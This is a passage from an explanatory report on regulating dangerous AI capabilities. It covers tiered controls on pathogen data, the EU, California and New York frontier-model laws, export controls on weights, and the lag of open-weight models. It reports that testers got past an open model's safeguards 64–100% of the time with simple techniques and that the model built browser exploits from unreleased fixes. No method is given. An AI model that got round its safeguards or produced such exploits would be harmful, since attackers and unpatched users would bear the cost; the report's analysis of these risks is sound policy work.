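A legal duty to exclude these viruses would be much clearer than a duty to exclude hazardous text, because biologists already classify viruses by what they infect. But the category is broad. It includes harmless viruses, crop diseases and the modified viruses used to deliver gene therapy, so a model trained without them can't help much with any of them. Someone with a model's weights can sometimes restore what its developers removed, although this was much harder with the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered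 data than with models whose safeguards were added after training.

Developers currently make these choices themselves. Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers who want controls on pathogen data, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there was no expert-backed guidance on which data posed meaningful risks, so some frontier developers made "their best guess".

### Controlling data before it becomes public

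At a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data that could help people misuse AI. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, followed with a proposal for restrictions on a narrow set of pathogen data. Bloomfield and colleagues set out a version with five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs):

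| Level | Data it would cover | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Users with managed access, whose use the provider logs |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics, such as which species they infect | Users with accredited identities |
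| BDL-3 | Data on traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Users with approval for a particular use |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses with enhanced traits | Users who have passed advance screening |

At the two highest levels, researchers would generally work in a secure computing environment. They would bring their software to the data and take away only results that someone had checked. Health researchers already use this method for patient records, though seldom to train large AI models.

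The proposed rules would apply only to newly created data, not to the viral genomes already in public databases, which anyone may have copied. This avoids the difficulty regulators had with Clearview, whose crawler can collect a deleted photograph again as long as the original is online. It also means the controls would reduce risk only if future data adds substantially to what a model can learn from existing data.

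Bloomfield and colleagues assume that it will, and that experiments on how viruses behave are particularly important. They concede that some models already predict viral traits from sequences alone. If future models can infer enough from sequences already in public databases, restricting new experiments would slow science without removing much of the capability. They therefore call for tests of how much each kind of data contributes.

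*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, instead proposes restricting access to risky biological tools and verifying their users. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia author, treats the two approaches as complementary. Unlike controls on new data, controls on a tool can cover what it learned from older public data, but they depend on the developer keeping the tool on its own servers.

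### Who would write the list, and who would pay

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. It would define the levels by virus family, type of experiment and quantity of data. Scientists would classify their own projects before starting, and a committee would review the classifications. Unlike many earlier American rules on research, these would bind private laboratories as well as those with government grants. If Congress didn't act, the National Institutes of Health could begin with its own grantees.

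A mandatory scheme would restrict what scientists may publish about their own work, so in the United States it would probably face the same objection as the encryption licences in *Bernstein*. The proposal's objective definitions, guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body address some of that court's criticisms. But officials would still decide in advance who may see a scientist's data, and no court has considered whether these safeguards would be enough.

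Defensive researchers would bear much of the burden. Committees that control access to human genetic data at the National Institutes of Health can take months to answer a request, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite complaints that some decisions seem arbitrary. Secure computing for AI is also expensive, so they ask Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories could use. Access matters especially to researchers in countries with few secure computing facilities. CEPI, an international vaccine funder, plans managed access for its own AI system and says a key challenge is reaching every responsible user, wherever they work.

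Delay could be most harmful at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), another post by a University of Virginia author, raises this problem. Scientists released the coronavirus's genome openly on 11 January 2020, and Moderna chose its vaccine's sequence two days later. The proposal would lift restrictions on pathogens that cause a "significant and ongoing disease outbreak", but officials in Wuhan had reported only 41 cases by then. To avoid a delay, someone would have had to decide almost immediately that the outbreak was significant.

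The genome alone might have fallen under BDL-1, so registered researchers could still have downloaded it quickly. Data from experiments on how the virus entered human cells would probably have fallen under BDL-3, and researchers would have needed approval for each use. An exemption that began automatically when laboratories reported a new human virus would avoid much of this delay but would also release data on a dangerous pathogen before anyone had assessed it.

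No single country could make the controls work for long. If American researchers had to keep a dataset in a secure environment while a laboratory elsewhere posted a similar one, any developer could train on the public one. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme would eventually need every country with major biological laboratories to adopt similar rules.

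## Legal duties on developers of frontier AI models

Controls on pathogen data fail if a similar dataset appears abroad, but a rule about the finished model applies wherever the developer got its data. The European Union, California and New York have adopted such rules, and their safety duties apply whether or not the training data was public. All three treat the amount of computation used in training as a rough sign of what a model can do.

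### What the three laws require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities rival those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate others. Developers must assess and mitigate the systemic risks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

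A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that accept its safety chapter agree to set a limit on acceptable risk and to proceed with a model only if the remaining risk is within that limit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

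These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, examine a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a model off the market. The Commission plans to start more gently, and describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice".

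California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the main duties as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issuing a report before releasing a new model, sending risk assessments to the state's emergency office and reporting critical safety incidents. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It includes expert-level help with a biological weapon among the ways a model could do this.

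New York's legislature originally went further, passing a RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended version closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the maximum penalties also fell by 90%.

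| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the main duties | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Frontier model and revenue above $500 million |
| Must the developer reduce the risk? | Yes | Only as far as its own framework promises | Only as far as its own framework promises |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
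| Status in December 2026 | In force and enforceable | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Of the three laws, only the EU's requires developers to reduce the risk of misuse regardless of what they have promised. The American laws mainly require developers to assess and disclose. The law firm Davis Polk says that large developers in New York must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, so breaking a published promise is an offence. But developers write their own frameworks, and a company with a vague one has less to violate than a company that commits itself to specific tests, which encourages vagueness. Publication does at least let outsiders compare companies and notice when one weakens its commitments.

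The penalties also differ greatly. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while a penalty of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information in a model's output if it is publicly available, in substantially similar form, from a source other than such a model. This exception makes sense when a chatbot repeats a single page, but it is harder to apply when a model assembles an answer from a hundred scattered papers, as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment did with their bomb design. A developer could argue that every fact was public, but the phrase "substantially similar form" favours a regulator, since a set of separate papers is not similar in form to a finished plan.

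Both state laws face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that a December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so the agencies would have to persuade a court or Congress to override one.

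### Export control and "published" technology

American export rules require a licence to send certain technology abroad or to share it with foreign nationals inside the country. They exclude most technology and software that is "published", meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. An engineer may therefore need a licence to email an unpublished chip design to a colleague in China, but not to send a published paper that contains the same design. The rules still cover some published items, including certain encryption software and files for making guns with a 3D printer.

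The first American attempt to control model weights contained the same exclusion. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It left out openly published weights, and also any closed model less powerful than the best open one. A licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can download an equivalent for free. But under this rule, every strong open release, from any country, would shrink the set of controlled models.

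The department announced in May 2025 that it would abandon the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in charge of export controls, formally rescinded it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and noted that nobody had ever enforced it.

For a few weeks in between, the government restricted access to two models by letter. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Reuters saw the letter, which cited fears that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched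 the models off for all customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

Clearview had faced the same problem of sorting people by country. It said it could not identify one country's residents, so it kept everyone's photographs. Anthropic shut everyone out when it could not tell who was American. The companies responded differently because Anthropic, unlike Clearview, had assets and staff within the regulator's reach.

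The department first let Anthropic release the models to some trusted partners, then withdrew the requirement after a review with the company, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In July the head of the export control agency told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the measure beforehand or needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

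As of early December 2026, no general American rule requires a licence to export model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule instead restricts advanced chips and the use of foreign data centres by companies based in China and certain other countries. Chips are a more promising target because they cannot be downloaded. Khawam likewise argues that export controls can work only at the right points in the supply chain, since developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The June letter burdened Anthropic, which had kept its weights private. If Anthropic had posted them online, it could have argued that they were published and therefore outside the export rules.

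### How much time an access limit buys

AI companies also limit access voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself, to selected organisations that defend computer systems. This restriction resembles the ACLU settlement that shut private buyers out of Clearview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, says that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model.

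A limit on closed models does not restrict open-weight ones, just as the limit on Clearview did not restrict PimEyes. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Those tests came from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Britain's AI Security Institute also found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of earlier open models.

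The value of an access limit therefore depends on how quickly open models catch up. If an open model matches a closed one *L* months after the closed one's release, and the restriction begins *d* months after that release, the restriction buys

*L* − *d* months.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind frontier models in cybersecurity, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A limit in place from the first day would provide that much time. If officials took two months to impose it, four or five months would remain.

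Epoch's figure may be slightly too high for this purpose. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They count back from October, but Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 by mid-August, about five months after GPT-5.4. But Mythos Preview scored 165 in April, and no open model had matched it by October. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

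Other measurements of the lag are shorter. AISI found in July 2026 that open models trailed by four to seven months on cybersecurity, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. On general ability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model 93 days behind on 3 December and the best American one 177 days behind. The best open model was not American, so an American law that kept American weights private would not have affected it.

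Legislatures cannot work this fast. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models two years after the Act entered into force, and New York's law takes effect more than a year after Hochul first signed it. A statute written in response to one dangerous model would take effect after an open equivalent was available, so legislatures have to create the legal power before anyone builds the model.

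A delay also helps only if defenders can act before it ends. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the flaws from fixes that Mozilla had written but users had not yet received. Finding 10,000 flaws early does little for people who have not installed the fixes when a capable open model appears. Six months can be enough for a well-run company to update its software, but it would seldom be enough to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

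Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models have made the debate about restricting closed ones moot. That goes too far, at least for software, because a head start of a few months has some value even if it is always temporary. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks the cyber risks of AI began to materialise in October 2026, with a series of critical vulnerabilities. He took reports of strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

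### Whether the help makes a difference

The case for restricting models in biology depends on how much they help someone who lacks training. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time, with the classifiers that block dangerous answers switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

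Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. More people in the model group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this result fell just short of statistical significance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial does not show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. At a baseline success rate of 6.6%, that increase would mean about 26 more successes per 1,000 novices. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real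 attacker would have to obtain, and split the work into separate tasks.

The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for newer ones. Anthropic's assessments have become less reassuring. In its September 2026 system card, the company treats Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which covers known types of weapon. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capabilities.

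SB 53 requires companies to disclose assessments like these, but the company that runs them has the most to lose from a bad result. The EU's power to examine a model directly is therefore more valuable than another report, provided the Commission has staff who can run the tests.

### Easier companies to reach, and harder mistakes to undo

| | Face search | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | A few small companies, above all Clearview and PimEyes | A few very large companies, mostly American and Chinese |
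| Cost of entry | Low enough for two engineers to launch PimEyes | Very high to train a leading model, low to use an open one |
| Assets within reach of courts | Clearview's are in the United States, PimEyes' are hard to find | Large for companies that sell worldwide, few for a foreign developer that only publishes weights |
| Copying | Clearview has never published its database | Anyone can copy open weights, while closed ones stay on company servers unless someone steals them |
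| Reversing the harm | A stalker cannot unlearn a name | Companies can repair software, but nobody can recall a released virus |

Regulators would find it easier to enforce the law against the largest closed developers than they have against Clearview. On a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training with 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million hours and cost about $139 million, excluding failed experiments and salaries. Few companies can spend that much, and those that do usually want European customers. Rome's civil court could make OpenAI guarantee its whole fine, which no European authority has managed to do with Clearview. The hardware is also concentrated. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022.

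A court can't control access to a model through its developer once the developer has published the weights. Clearview's database is useful only to people the company lets in, so a court can restrict access by ordering the company to do so. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, so an order against it would not affect the copies on other people's computers. AISI notes that a developer that releases open weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

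The EU AI Act covers developers who publish their models' weights. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk, in which case the developer must still assess and mitigate that risk. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) nevertheless finds significant gaps in how the Act and its code of practice deal with open-weight models. A duty to watch for misuse does little when the developer cannot see who is using the model. The useful duties are those that apply before publication, such as testing the model and, if the results are bad, keeping the weights private.

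### When the customer is the government

The ACLU settlement left governments free to use Clearview. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon, its customer, would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and retaliated by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in October. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

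Anthropic also needs influence over its models to enforce any restriction on users. A developer with enough control to block terrorists can also block military users. The Pentagon reasonably worries that a supplier might disable a system during a war, but if the government treats that control as a threat, companies have a reason to give it up. The state laws offer little help, since SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

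### Consumer law as a substitute

Without a federal statute on frontier models, American agencies and campaigners have turned to general business law. The FTC confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. A subpoena only requires a company to hand over evidence, and the agency has not accused either company of breaking the law.

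If it does, deception will probably be easier to prove than unfairness, as it was in most of the agency's orders to destroy models. A company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have has misled its customers, whether or not anyone can measure the danger. The state laws may help because they force developers to publish safety promises that an agency can check. But a company that releases a dangerous model without making any promises hasn't deceived anyone.

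On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the threat AI poses to humanity.

California's unfair competition law lets courts issue broad injunctions, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. Organisations can sometimes meet that condition by showing that they diverted resources to counter the challenged practice. It will be harder to persuade a judge to halt an industry because of harm that has mostly not happened yet, when the legislature has considered the same danger and chosen to require disclosure.

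### Should the capability be the target?

The argument for regulating capability is that the alternatives fail. A rule about sources has little to prohibit when the sources are lawful to read, and deleting them does not remove what a model has already learned. A duty to test for dangerous capabilities applies whatever sources a model was trained on, and it also covers a model that derived the dangerous steps without finding them in any source.

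Thresholds are a weak point. Lawmakers cannot easily write "able to help build a weapon" into a statute, so they have used a number of training operations instead. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights. If training had used all of them on each of 30 trillion tokens, at six operations per weight per token, it would have taken about 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to meet the threshold for the EU's presumption but not the one in California's law. The number of tokens is an assumption, but the estimate shows how a model that can attack browsers might fall outside a law about frontier models.

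Lower compute thresholds would catch more harmless models, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The EU combines a threshold with a power to designate other models, which handles these problems better than a threshold alone. But it also gives officials more discretion, whereas under a fixed threshold a company can tell whether it is covered and plan accordingly.

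Critics also fear that such laws entrench the largest firms, which can easily afford testing, legal advice and months of talks with regulators. These expenses could put a start-up out of business. The $500 million revenue threshold in both American laws largely addresses this concern, but it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model from most duties. Access limits are more worrying. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their models with the strongest hacking skills, so two companies decide which security researchers get the best tools. A small firm that they turn away may have to rely on an open model that is months behind the tools of the attackers it fears most.

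The objection from open science is the hardest to answer. Researchers can run an open model on their own machines, keep their data private and repeat an experiment years later without worrying that the provider has changed the model. AISI uses open weights for some of its own safety research. A law that kept the strongest weights private would make outside scientists depend on the companies they are supposed to check. In the United States, a licensing scheme would also raise the unsettled question of whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building in constitutional safeguards whatever the answer.

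A legislature could reduce this drawback by restricting only models that fail a specific test of dangerous ability, and by giving qualified researchers secure access to them. Developers could still publish most open models. But someone must run the test before release, because a regulator can't withhold a model that is already public.
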